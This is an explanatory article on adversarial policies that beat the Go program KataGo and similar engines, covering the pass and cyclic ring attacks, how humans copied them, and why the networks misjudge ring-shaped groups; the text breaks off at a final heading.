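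Training against a victim that searches takes a lot of computation, because the computation for each game grows in proportion to the victim's visits, and each visit runs the large KataGo network. The cyclic adversary needed about a million games, less than 2% of the 57 million that KataGo had played in training, but its computation as a percentage of KataGo's was several times higher than that.

The adversary's training compute was 14% of KataGo's according to the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, and about 10% according to the 2024 paper by Tseng and colleagues. Both papers use the same figure for the adversary but different estimates for KataGo. Nobody knows exactly how much compute KataGo used, because volunteers did much of the training on their own computers.

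KataGo's developers had recorded the cost of an earlier part of the training, which took 6,730 GPU-days and used 1,229 million training examples. By the time of the attack, the total had reached 2,899 million examples. Wang and colleagues assumed that the later examples cost as much on average as the earlier ones:

6,730 × 2,899 / 1,229 ≈ 15,900 GPU-days

They described this as a minimum, because the volunteers' computers ran larger networks on average and searched more for each move. Tseng and colleagues tried to account for both differences. They took the cost per example from the last 118.5 days of the recorded training, when KataGo was already using large networks, which comes to 7.16 GPU-days per million examples. They then added 25% for the extra search and applied this rate to the 1,669 million later examples:

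6,730 + 1,669 × 7.16 × 1.25 ≈ 21,700 GPU-days

Dividing 2,223 by these two totals gives 14% and 10%. The later figure is probably closer to the truth, although the 25% is a rough guess. On either estimate, training the pass adversary took about 0.1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

### An exploit or just a stronger player?

A program could beat KataGo by being better at Go. For example, other researchers might find a more efficient training method and produce a stronger player for a fraction of KataGo's cost. Wang and colleagues wrote that this might be an important result but that they would hesitate to call it an attack.

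Some tests of exploitability don't distinguish an attacker that has found a trick from one that is better overall. *Reinforcement Learning* describes such a test for the fighting game Street Fighter. A standard learning algorithm trains against a fixed player until it stops improving, and its success rate is then a reasonable estimate of how exploitable that player is, even though both kinds of attacker would score equally well.

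Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation the adversary used in training and during games, which rules out the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer or letting it search deeper. They also looked for non-transitivity and confirmed it with games in which the adversary, which beats KataGo, lost to a novice.

KataGo's own checkpoints provide similar evidence. As the pass adversary trained, it kept winning nearly every game against the 2022 network, but its win rate against the much weaker quarter-trained checkpoint fell to around 22%. A player improving at Go in general should have found the weaker opponent easier. Against the patched network with 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own and gained nothing from more, whereas KataGo keeps getting stronger as its search budget grows.

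The patch let the researchers directly test why the pass adversary wins. It cut the adversary's win rate from over 99% to zero but barely changed KataGo's playing strength. The patched network won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits.

But a patch can create a new weakness. In a side experiment, the researchers started an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random settings and trained it against the patched network. It learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The right choice there is to pass, but the patch prevented KataGo from passing. This adversary consistently beat the patched network and lost to the unpatched one, so its attack depended on the patch. The original cyclic adversary's attack doesn't, since it wins slightly more often against the unpatched network.

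The researchers also tested whether a program could beat KataGo just by playing strangely. They wrote simple programs that played random moves, played around the edge of the board, or mirrored KataGo's moves. The best one won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched 2022 network without search, but none did well once KataGo had even 4 visits per move. Against the patched network, they almost never won. The cyclic adversary therefore succeeded because of what it had learned about KataGo, not just because it played oddly.

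## What do the attacks do on the board?

The pass adversary gets KataGo to end a game that KataGo could easily win by playing on. The cyclic adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. When the pass attack appeared in November 2022, many Go players objected that it exploited the way computers count the score and revealed no weakness in KataGo's play. The cyclic attack followed within a month. It wins by capturing stones, so it works under any common scoring rule.

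### The pass attack

The pass adversary seems to be losing badly for the whole game. According to *Pass attack*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, the adversary takes territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead on points.

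Tromp-Taylor scoring treats every stone left on the board as alive. An empty point counts for a player only if it isn't connected through empty points to an opponent's stone, so one stray opposing stone can keep a whole area from counting.

The invented position below shows the effect on a 5×5 board. KataGo (White) holds the left side, and the adversary (Black) holds the right.

```
    a  b  c  d  e
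5   .  B  W  B  .
4   .  .  W  B  B
3   W  W  W  B  .
2   .  .  W  B  B
1   B  .  W  B  .
```

The black stones at b5 and a1 are dead, because White can capture them whenever it likes. Two human players would agree on this and take them off before counting. Ignoring White's bonus for moving second, the two methods give opposite winners:

| Scoring | White (KataGo) | Black (adversary) |
|---|---|---|
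| Human convention | 7 stones + 8 empty points = 15 | 7 stones + 3 empty points = 10 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 7 stones + 0 empty points = 7 | 9 stones + 3 empty points = 12 |

If White passes here, Black passes and wins 12–7.

As an exception, the rules in the experiments remove dead stones from inside the territory of a pass-alive group, meaning one that the opponent could never capture even if its owner passed on every turn. White's group isn't pass-alive yet, because Black could capture it with five moves in a row, at a4, b4, b2, a2 and b1. One more white stone at a4 would give the group two eyes that Black could never fill. Both black stones would then be removed, and White would win 15–10. White loses the game by passing, even though playing on would not lower White's score under this kind of scoring.

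Against the 2022 KataGo network without search, the pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. To check whether passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues looked at a sample of 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move before the end, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, and the network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was in fact one move away from losing by an average of 86.

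The adversary's own network estimated its chance of winning the same games at 98.6%, close to the true figure of 98.8%. So a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network had not learned to because the games were so different from its self-play games.

The researchers' hand-written programs, such as the one that plays around the edge of the board, almost never beat KataGo as Black, because their wins usually depended on White's bonus points. The pass adversary, by contrast, won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

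### Does a win like this count?

A player posted one of the sample games on the Online Go Server forum, in a thread called *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), and asked whether people could use the trick to climb the server's rankings. The first person to reply said that White, played by KataGo, had won because all the borders were sealed. Another player wrote that the researchers had beaten the server or the rule set, not KataGo. The trick would not work on that server because all its rule sets let players remove dead stones before counting.

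Commenters on the forum LessWrong made similar objections to the paper by Wang and colleagues. One argued that KataGo's developers had built it for people, who would find it tiresome to play a program that captured every dead stone. On this view, KataGo was right to pass, and the researchers had tested it under rules it was not designed for.

The researchers replied that KataGo had trained on these rules. Its training varies the rules from game to game and gives the network the current rules as input, and the combination used in the experiments was at least as common as any other. David Wu estimated that this combination made up a few per cent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in minor points, such as the ko rule. The researchers had also switched off KataGo's options for passing sooner to suit human opponents.

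On LessWrong, Tony Wang added that KataGo would have lost the published sample games under every area-scoring rule set it had ever supported. KataGo ignores dead stones only when they could not survive even with unlimited moves in a row, and the stones in those games could have survived under that condition.

KataGo's behavior when it searches is better evidence than either side's reading of the rules. If KataGo were passing because it was playing by human rules, more search would not stop it from passing. But with a short search, KataGo finds that it loses if it passes and the adversary then passes too, so it plays on. One Go player on LessWrong had claimed that the attack depended on a mismatch between the training rules and the test rules. After checking KataGo's definition of pass-alive groups, this player withdrew the claim and called it surprising that self-play had left such a weakness.

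The critics had a stronger case when they doubted that the weakness mattered. Early versions of the paper reported success against KataGo with search. An abstract quoted in the Online Go Server thread gives a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits, and in the workshop version Wang and colleagues reported winning more than half their games against KataGo at near-superhuman strength. When Wu tried to reproduce this, he found that the adversary's positions did make the network more likely to pass, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. The 2023 paper's results are much closer to his. Its pass adversary cannot beat the 2022 network once KataGo has 32 visits, and people rarely run KataGo with so few.

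Early passes had caused trouble before. A former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled in the thread that a cheat had once found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. When a second person copied the trick, the moderator shut down all the affected bots. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots were back within days.

The pass attack therefore exposes a real but narrow failure of KataGo's network under rules it had trained on. The failure is in deciding when to stop playing, and it gives little evidence of how well KataGo fights or how it would do at superhuman strength.

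### The pass-alive defence

The patch that blocked the attack is a rule written into KataGo's code. After the search finishes, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero if KataGo has any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. In the small position above, White would have to keep playing until its group was pass-alive.

The patch also stops KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory. Otherwise, a program that was not allowed to pass might fill its own eyes until the opponent could capture the whole group.

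The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched network. But the patch makes KataGo play on long after the result is clear, which annoys human opponents. It also relies on a hand-written method for finding pass-alive groups, whereas KataGo learned most of the rest of its play. A player in the Online Go Server thread had suggested much the same fix and predicted that it would make KataGo no fun to play against.

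The player who started that thread came to agree that the pass attack wasn't really a win. They said they would love to see a true attack on KataGo but weren't sure one was possible. On 30 November 2022 they added a link at the top of the thread to a new version of the paper with much better attacks.

### How a ring of stones dies

The new adversary had to capture a large group to beat the patched program. It gets KataGo to surround a small group, then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. The invented diagram below shows the last stage on part of a larger board. KataGo is now Black, and the outer white stones connect to safe groups beyond the diagram. The letters x and y mark empty points.

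```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  x  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  y
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The 14 black stones form a ring with two liberties, x on the inside and y on the outside. The five white stones in the middle have only one liberty, x. If Black plays at x, it captures those five stones, and the ring is then safe because it has enough space inside for two eyes.

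Suppose Black plays elsewhere instead. White fills y, which leaves the ring with one liberty. Black can still save everything by playing at x. If Black plays elsewhere again, White plays at x and captures the ring. The 20 points of the ring and its inside then go to White instead of Black, a difference of 40 points in the final score.

A beginner who has learned to count liberties would play at x. In real games the ring is larger and has more liberties, and the encirclement often has gaps. KataGo therefore usually has many chances to save the ring and more than one way to do it.

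Closing the ring also looks like a success for KataGo, because the ring seems to have trapped the stones inside. At a conference, Wang and colleagues presented the attack using a game that Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, had played by hand. KataGo was about 50 points ahead before Pelrine began to surround the ring.

### One game from start to finish

FAR AI's *Game analysis* includes Pelrine's annotations of a typical win by the adversary. KataGo played Black with the patch and searched 1,600 visits per move. The adversary was a slightly earlier version than the final one and searched 600.

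The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. This group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge, which let KataGo control the centre.

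Giving away the centre probably helped the attack. Pelrine suspects that KataGo leaves many of the adversary's later moves there unanswered because its position there is already so strong. A player far ahead in one part of the board can usually safely ignore moves there.

On move 74, the adversary started using its apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left, and it completed the encirclement over more than 100 moves. Those stones had formed a ring around the small group, with no connection to KataGo's other groups.

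KataGo had its last chance to save the ring at move 189. Pelrine marks a single point where a black stone would have saved it and won the game by a huge margin. He thinks any human at KataGo's normal level would find such a move trivially easy, and even someone who had played for a few months might see it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that no move could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

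Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, KataGo had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six, KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another of its groups. These are the normal ways to save such a group, but they don't prove that KataGo had detected the danger, since a player who is well ahead often makes the same moves to tidy up. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but made a mistake that let KataGo escape.

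### How the attack developed

The adversary didn't begin with rings. Pelrine sampled its games at about every tenth of its training, five against each of four versions of patched KataGo. In every win he examined, the adversary made one decisive capture that KataGo had misjudged. KataGo never lost these games just by playing too cautiously.

Early in training, the adversary mainly beat the weakest version of KataGo. Pelrine found no consistent plan in these games. The captures tended to come quickly, and they suggested that KataGo's early networks often misjudge liberties when playing without search.

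The adversary developed a clear method after about 220 million of its 545 million training steps. It let KataGo build one enormous group with few liberties and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected. Only a minority of these groups were rings. The method worked against the 2022 network without search but almost never when the network had 4,096 visits.

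The earliest version of KataGo did better against this method than the stronger versions. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the large group. Pelrine doesn't think it understood the positions any better. Human beginners often survive traps in the same way. The stronger versions used those moves to gain points elsewhere, which is better play against almost any other opponent.

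From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It still struggled against versions of KataGo that used search until nearly 500 million steps, probably because its traps led to a capture within a move or two, which search could detect in advance. Towards the end of training, it learned to set traps in which KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came several moves earlier, and it began to consistently beat KataGo even when KataGo used thousands of visits.

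This kind of training can also find weaknesses that don't involve rings. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a later adversary that gets a retrained KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

### How often the cyclic attack wins

The finished adversary played about a thousand games against the 2022 network in each of four settings:

| KataGo's search | Pass-alive defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
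|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The adversary trained only against the patched program, but its wins don't depend on the patch. The gap between 95.7% and 97.3% is barely larger than chance would produce with this many games.

The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* includes ten sample games against the patched network with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

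The attack also needs space. The adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12, whereas the pass adversary won on every size it had trained on.

Of the hand-written programs, only the one that mirrors its opponent's moves ever beat the patched network.

### What KataGo predicts while it is losing

In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo's value head puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is usually too late to save the game. Pelrine examined 25 randomly chosen wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and found that KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of about six moves before the ring could be captured.

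Wang and colleagues measured these errors with cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual result. A network that gives both players an even chance has a loss of 0.69. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance and then loses, p is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's loss stayed well above its self-play level for most of the game and fell to near that level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

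In some games the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. One example is a game in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and without the patch. The swings came during a ko fight, when the players were taking turns to capture and recapture a stone:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
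| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273 and won by 140.5 points. During the fight, its estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident, even though its network is far smaller.

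## Can people copy the attack, and does it work on other programs?

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He then used it, without computer help during the games, to beat several programs that no professional could expect to beat by ordinary play.

### Pelrine's games

Most of Pelrine's games were on the Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. *Human games* reports that he still captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games are too few to measure his win rate precisely (a true rate of 70% would be compatible with this result), but a top professional playing normally would expect to lose nearly all of them.

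Pelrine also played JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. With two stones, Shin Jin-seo lost one of his three games against KataGo.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, an older open program, when each searched 100,000 visits per move. This version of KataGo used a network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. That network was newer than the 2022 one and probably at least as strong. These wins show that the attack can work against that much search, but not how often it does. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move, he won six of nine games.

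The *Financial Times* reported the result on 18 February 2023, and other outlets repeated its tally of 14 wins in 15 games. They generally named the opponent as KataGo, without explaining that it was one particular bot on KGS. They also disagreed about how good Pelrine was. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* ranked him second among American amateurs, while TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* put him one level below the top amateur grade. The second is more likely, since *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* interprets his American rating as amateur 6 dan, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess.

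Choi also called it the first human win against AI since Lee Sedol's in 2016. RobertJasiek shared the news on a Go forum in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, but another member replied that a 5-kyu player had reported using the exploit successfully about two months earlier. A 5-kyu player is an ordinary club player, far weaker than Pelrine.

### The method, step by step

Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's method as three steps, and the forum post adds practical advice for each:

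1. **Place the bait.** Build a small group inside the program's area, with barely enough room to live, and let the program surround it. The surrounding stones become the ring.
2. **Surround the ring.** Place stones loosely around the outside. They don't need to form a living group of their own, as long as they stop the ring from connecting to the program's other stones.
3. **Close in.** Fill the ring's liberties until the program can no longer save it, and do this before the program starts to defend.

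The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout the game for the capture to decide the result. Pelrine did not do this in his one loss to JBXKata005.

The attack starts by baiting the program into forming a loop with its own stones, a necessary step that is easy to miss. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* described the method as surrounding an opponent's group with a large loop of stones while distracting the computer elsewhere. Someone following that description would skip the bait and attack an ordinary group, which strong programs defend well.

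Four of Pelrine's games followed much the same timetable:

| Opponent | Bait in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

In the third game, the ring was already beyond saving at move 189, although it still had several liberties. The bot played on for nearly 50 moves.

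### Why the method survives sloppy play

The attacker gets free moves because the program often plays elsewhere when it should be defending. Suppose the ring has ten liberties and the attacker's stones have six. If both sides fill liberties in turn and the attacker starts, the program wins easily because it needs six moves and the attacker needs ten. But the program has only nine turns before the attacker's tenth move. If it plays four of them elsewhere, it fills only five liberties and loses the ring. The forum post therefore advises players to start the race even when they seem to have too few liberties to win it.

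For the same reason, the surrounding stones can have gaps. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had completed a ring around the bot's group by move 141, but the ring had many defects. The bot could easily have made two eyes inside or captured key stones, but did neither. Against a human of the same strength, any one of those defects would have lost Pelrine the game.

The cyclic attack also works from many positions and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so a player who understands the plan can adapt when the program does something unexpected. Strong programs have had other weaknesses in particular openings, but the attacker has to remember the right moves to exploit them, and the developer can add those moves to the training games.

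Copying the attack still takes some skill. According to the forum post, readers probably couldn't do it themselves, while Pelrine called it "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", Engadget reported. The 5-kyu player's result suggests that Pelrine was closer to right, at least against weaker settings. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, the Online Go Server thread, one user asked a successful player whether the method also worked when KataGo used more visits.

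### Copying the attacks on defended programs

KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, and researchers trained new adversaries against the improved versions. Tseng and colleagues report that Pelrine studied these adversaries' games too and reproduced several of their attacks. He also beat a program that the team built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

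| Attack | Program | Visits when Pelrine won | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift: KataGo gives away two stones and a dead group comes back to life | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| Continuous: a ring attack that needs carefully built cutting shapes | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Took more than 20 attempts |
| Big: a larger ring around a larger bait | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Worked on the third attempt |
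| Ring attack similar to the original | Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | Easiest of the four |

The gift attack was hard to scale up because it needs two conditions that conflict. KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but its search must not go a few moves further and find the heavy loss that follows. If there are valuable points elsewhere, KataGo takes those instead. If there aren't, its search concentrates on the area around the gift and finds the problem. The trained adversary could balance these conditions well enough to win most games at 512 visits, but Pelrine couldn't.

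A ring attack lets a person set the trap more moves before the capture, as the original adversary learned to do. In February 2023, Wu predicted in RobertJasiek's thread that people could probably keep beating the newest network this way. The network had mostly improved in positions close to the capture.

When Pelrine won with the continuous attack, he added a trick that the trained adversary doesn't seem to use. His final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search the moves that captured the ring. KataGo chose the same losing reply when it searched with 4,096 visits.

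These results show that the first round of retraining left weaknesses that a person could exploit, although some took far more work than the original. They don't give win rates, because they come from one expert who chose when to stop trying.

### The trained adversary against other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the original cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two older open programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. To check that both were superhuman at these settings, the researchers matched them against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, which they estimate is above human level. Both programs won most of their games against KataGo.

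The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It had never played either program before, and its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

One commenter on the forum post took the low win rates to mean that only KataGo had the weakness. Tony Wang replied that even 3.5% was far too high for the adversary, which loses to novices. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, enough to rank in the world's top 250.

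The rating formula gives a rough idea of how unlikely the wins were. The adversary's games against people put it more than 2,000 points below a top professional. With a gap of 2,000 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 100,000:

1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) ≈ 0.00001

That comes to about 0.003 expected wins in the 274 games against the two programs, and the adversary won 13. The formula's exact numbers are unreliable across such a large gap, but no reasonable correction would make 13 wins look like luck. Wang also pointed out that the adversary won these games by capturing rings, so the wins didn't come from crashes or scoring oddities. The commenter withdrew the objection.

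The rates were probably low because the adversary had fitted its play so closely to KataGo. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on individual positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings. He suggested that the programs' different preferences might make a ring easier or harder to set up, but that the main difference was that nobody had trained the adversary against them. Pelrine's results support this. He won two thirds of his games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000, because he could adjust his plan to his opponent.

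### Other players and closed programs

Other people soon reproduced the attack. Wang and colleagues list human wins against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a Chinese program that gives professionals a two-stone handicap. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

In February 2023, Tony Wang's only evidence that FineArt was vulnerable was a Bilibili video in which it and Golaxy, another Chinese program, misjudged prepared ring positions. He cautioned that this didn't prove anyone could create such positions in a real game. By July, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) listed FineArt among the programs with the weakness, and the 2023 paper reported that people had beaten it. Tseng and colleagues later added Golaxy to the list.

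FineArt and Golaxy are closed, so outsiders can't run their networks on chosen positions, as the researchers did with KataGo. But a person who has learned the attack can use it without that access. Wang and colleagues concluded that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it against a closed one, as in the wins against FineArt.

However, all the open programs on the list follow AlphaZero's design and learn mainly from self-play, and the closed ones probably do too. The transfers show that the weakness is common to this family of programs, but they provide little evidence about Go programs built on other principles.

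### Would people have found it without a program?

The method is simple enough that a person might have found it unaided, and part of it was already known. Wu wrote in the thread RobertJasiek started that the weakness with rings was first discovered in about 2020 or 2021, when he tested it on several programs. Human players also knew about such groups. According to Wu, a notable one appears in top-level play every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world. Anyone who knew that programs misjudged rings could in principle have asked how to make a program build one.

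As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the weakness before they trained their adversary. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse their games. The researchers themselves learned of the weakness only after training the adversary, and people won with the method only after the adversary's games were available to study.

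To beat KataGo, a player had to know not only that it misjudged rings, but also that it would readily build one around a small group and then leave it undefended long enough for a slow encirclement to succeed. Both behaviors are hard to guess because a strong human opponent would do neither. Testing the idea also meant giving up most of the board early, and most players would have resigned or changed plan long before the ring was in danger. The adversary did not have these habits, and it played about a million games.

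The timing suggests that the automated search mattered, though nobody can know whether someone would eventually have found the method by hand. After Wu discovered that the networks misjudged rings, at least a year passed before anyone is known to have used the weakness to win games. After the adversary's games became public, an ordinary club player reported success within weeks.

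## Why do the programs misjudge ring-shaped groups?

Nobody has traced the exact calculation that goes wrong when KataGo evaluates a large ring. The most detailed explanation comes from KataGo's creator, Wu, in the forum discussion of whether any Go program is superhuman. He suggested that the network had learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but counts the same liberties repeatedly when a group closes into a loop. He added that large loops are so rare in self-play that training would have done little to correct the error.

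Others think self-play is a more important cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face the strategies that would expose its mistakes. Wu's explanation depends partly on the kind of neural network KataGo uses, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a different kind and attacked it too.

### The closed loop triggers the mistake

One commenter doubted that liberty counting fully explained the errors, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems involving groups with internal liberties. Wu thought this supported his view, since KataGo fails consistently once a large loop is present. He had edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a connected loop. Diagonal neighbours aren't connected in Go, so he could break a ring at a corner without giving the stones inside a way out. KataGo then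 judged the positions correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside.

These edits are good evidence that the closed loop triggers the mistake, but they don't show what the network computes in that case. Another commenter thought KataGo had learned a flawed version of the rule that groups with two eyes are alive. Such an error could also be limited to closed rings, for example if the network treated the inside of a ring as safe eye space.

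The programs can misjudge a group even before the ring is complete. In the game that Pelrine annotated, the ring still lacked one stone when KataGo missed its last chance to save it. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats a ring with one stone missing as a closed one.

### How a count goes wrong around a ring

KataGo uses a convolutional neural network. Each convolution computes new values for a point on the board from the values at that point and its eight neighbours, so information moves only one point per convolution. Wu compared this to a game of telephone in which every point keeps passing messages to its neighbours. The global pooling layers are an exception, because they pass summaries of the whole board.

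He thinks training could easily lead such a network to count liberties by passing running totals along connected stones. Suppose a stone's eastern neighbour reports three liberties from its side, and the stone itself has one liberty to the north. The stone then reports four to its western neighbour. Another set of messages carries the liberties on the western side eastwards. If l(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i, its message to a neighbour j is

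m(i→j) = l(i) + the sum of m(k→i) over all neighbours k except j

Each stone calculates the group's total by adding its own liberties to the counts in the messages it receives. In a group that branches but never closes on itself, which mathematicians call a tree, only one path connects any two stones, so each stone counts each liberty once and gets the right total.

In the invented position below, B, C and S all mark black stones, and each o marks a liberty of the ring. The ring has 14 stones and four liberties, and each liberty touches only one black stone.

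```
.  W  o  W  W  W  .
W  C  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  o  W  S  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
o  B  B  B  B  B  o
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The nearest liberty to S is two stones away in one direction and twelve in the other, so its message reaches S after two rounds and again after twelve. The messages keep circling, adding the same liberty to S's count twice more every 14 rounds. If C is white instead of black, the ring becomes a line of 13 stones with the same four liberties. Messages then stop at the ends of the line, so S's count includes each liberty only once.

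| Rounds of messages | Count at S, closed ring | Count at S, with C white |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 26 | 16 | 4 |
| 40 | 24 | 4 |

The count at S is correct after six rounds, but the method has no rule for stopping there. After 40 rounds, one for each block of the 2022 KataGo network, the count reaches 24. White can capture the ring in four moves, but a network using a count of 24 would evaluate the ring as needing no defense.

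A real network might not add up liberties this literally, but it would face the same problem. To count correctly around a loop, the messages would also have to include where each liberty came from or which part of the loop they had already covered. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are easier because a few layers can cover the whole shape. They are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes.

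KataGo's design poses a problem for this explanation. The network's input already marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network has to count liberties itself only when a group has four or more. Yet KataGo's predictions often stay confident until a move or so before the capture, when the ring should have few enough liberties for the input to mark it. Either the false count outweighs the correct input, or the network is also getting something else wrong. Wu allowed that he might have some of the details wrong, but he was more than 70% confident that convolutions and a shortage of examples were the main reason for the failure.

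### Too rare to be worth learning

Large rings are so rare that the simple method nearly always gives the right answer. Wu thinks this is probably why the programs didn't learn a better one.

Some evidence for this came when KataGo's developers changed training so that a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started with rings already on the board. Within two months, the policy and value predictions had changed greatly in many ring positions and were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of ring fight were proving harder to learn than others. Wu concluded that ring positions must previously have been much rarer in self-play than a few tenths of a percent.

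KataGo made this improvement while still using convolutions, so they can't have made it impossible to learn about rings. The original cyclic adversary is a small convolutional network, but it trained on games full of rings and judges them more steadily than KataGo does. Wang and colleagues suspect that it still misjudges some rings, which may be why it sometimes fails to capture one when it could.

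### An opponent with the same blind spot

When KataGo plays against itself, both copies misjudge rings in the same way. If one copy builds a ring that the other could capture, the other also rates it as safe, so it is unlikely to play the dozens of moves needed to surround it. The ring usually survives, and the value head then trains on a game that seems to confirm the mistake. Search and random variation occasionally lead to a capture, but only in the tiny share of games that contain a large ring.

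Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. The program can then settle on a way of judging groups that works against itself but fails on rings. A member of Tony Wang's team had raised a similar possibility in the discussion with Wu. He noted that some multi-agent learning researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The theorem that idealised self-play converges to unexploitable play doesn't rule this out, because KataGo's training doesn't meet its conditions.

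Other shared weaknesses of Go programs fit this explanation. Several programs used to misplay ladders and a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, and developers had to add specific countermeasures for both. Convolutions seem unlikely to have caused the trouble with the flying dagger, since it is a particular sequence of moves.

Both explanations rely on rings being rare in the training games, but they differ on how much the type of network matters. If convolutions push training towards a bad shortcut, a network without them should judge rings better. If self-play is the main problem, that network should have similar trouble when trained in the same way.

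### How both causes could act together

One commenter replied to the team's question that the two explanations are compatible. The commenter imagined a convolutional network that cannot recognise rings in general. An attacker learns to create rings in the top left corner of the board, and the network learns to avoid them there. The attacker then switches to the top right, and the network learns to avoid rings there but forgets about the top left. This could continue from corner to corner indefinitely, because the network never learns the general rule and can't win at Go by refusing to surround anything.

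In this example, the type of network makes the right response hard to learn, and training against one opponent at a time produces a cycle of inferior responses. The commenter suggested that the network might be unable to detect a whole ring because information spreads across the board too slowly. That claim is probably too strong for KataGo. Opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart, and each of the 2022 network's 40 blocks has two convolutions, so information can cross the board more than four times. According to Wu, information can travel far enough, but it causes errors by continuing to circulate around the ring.

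### What happens inside the network

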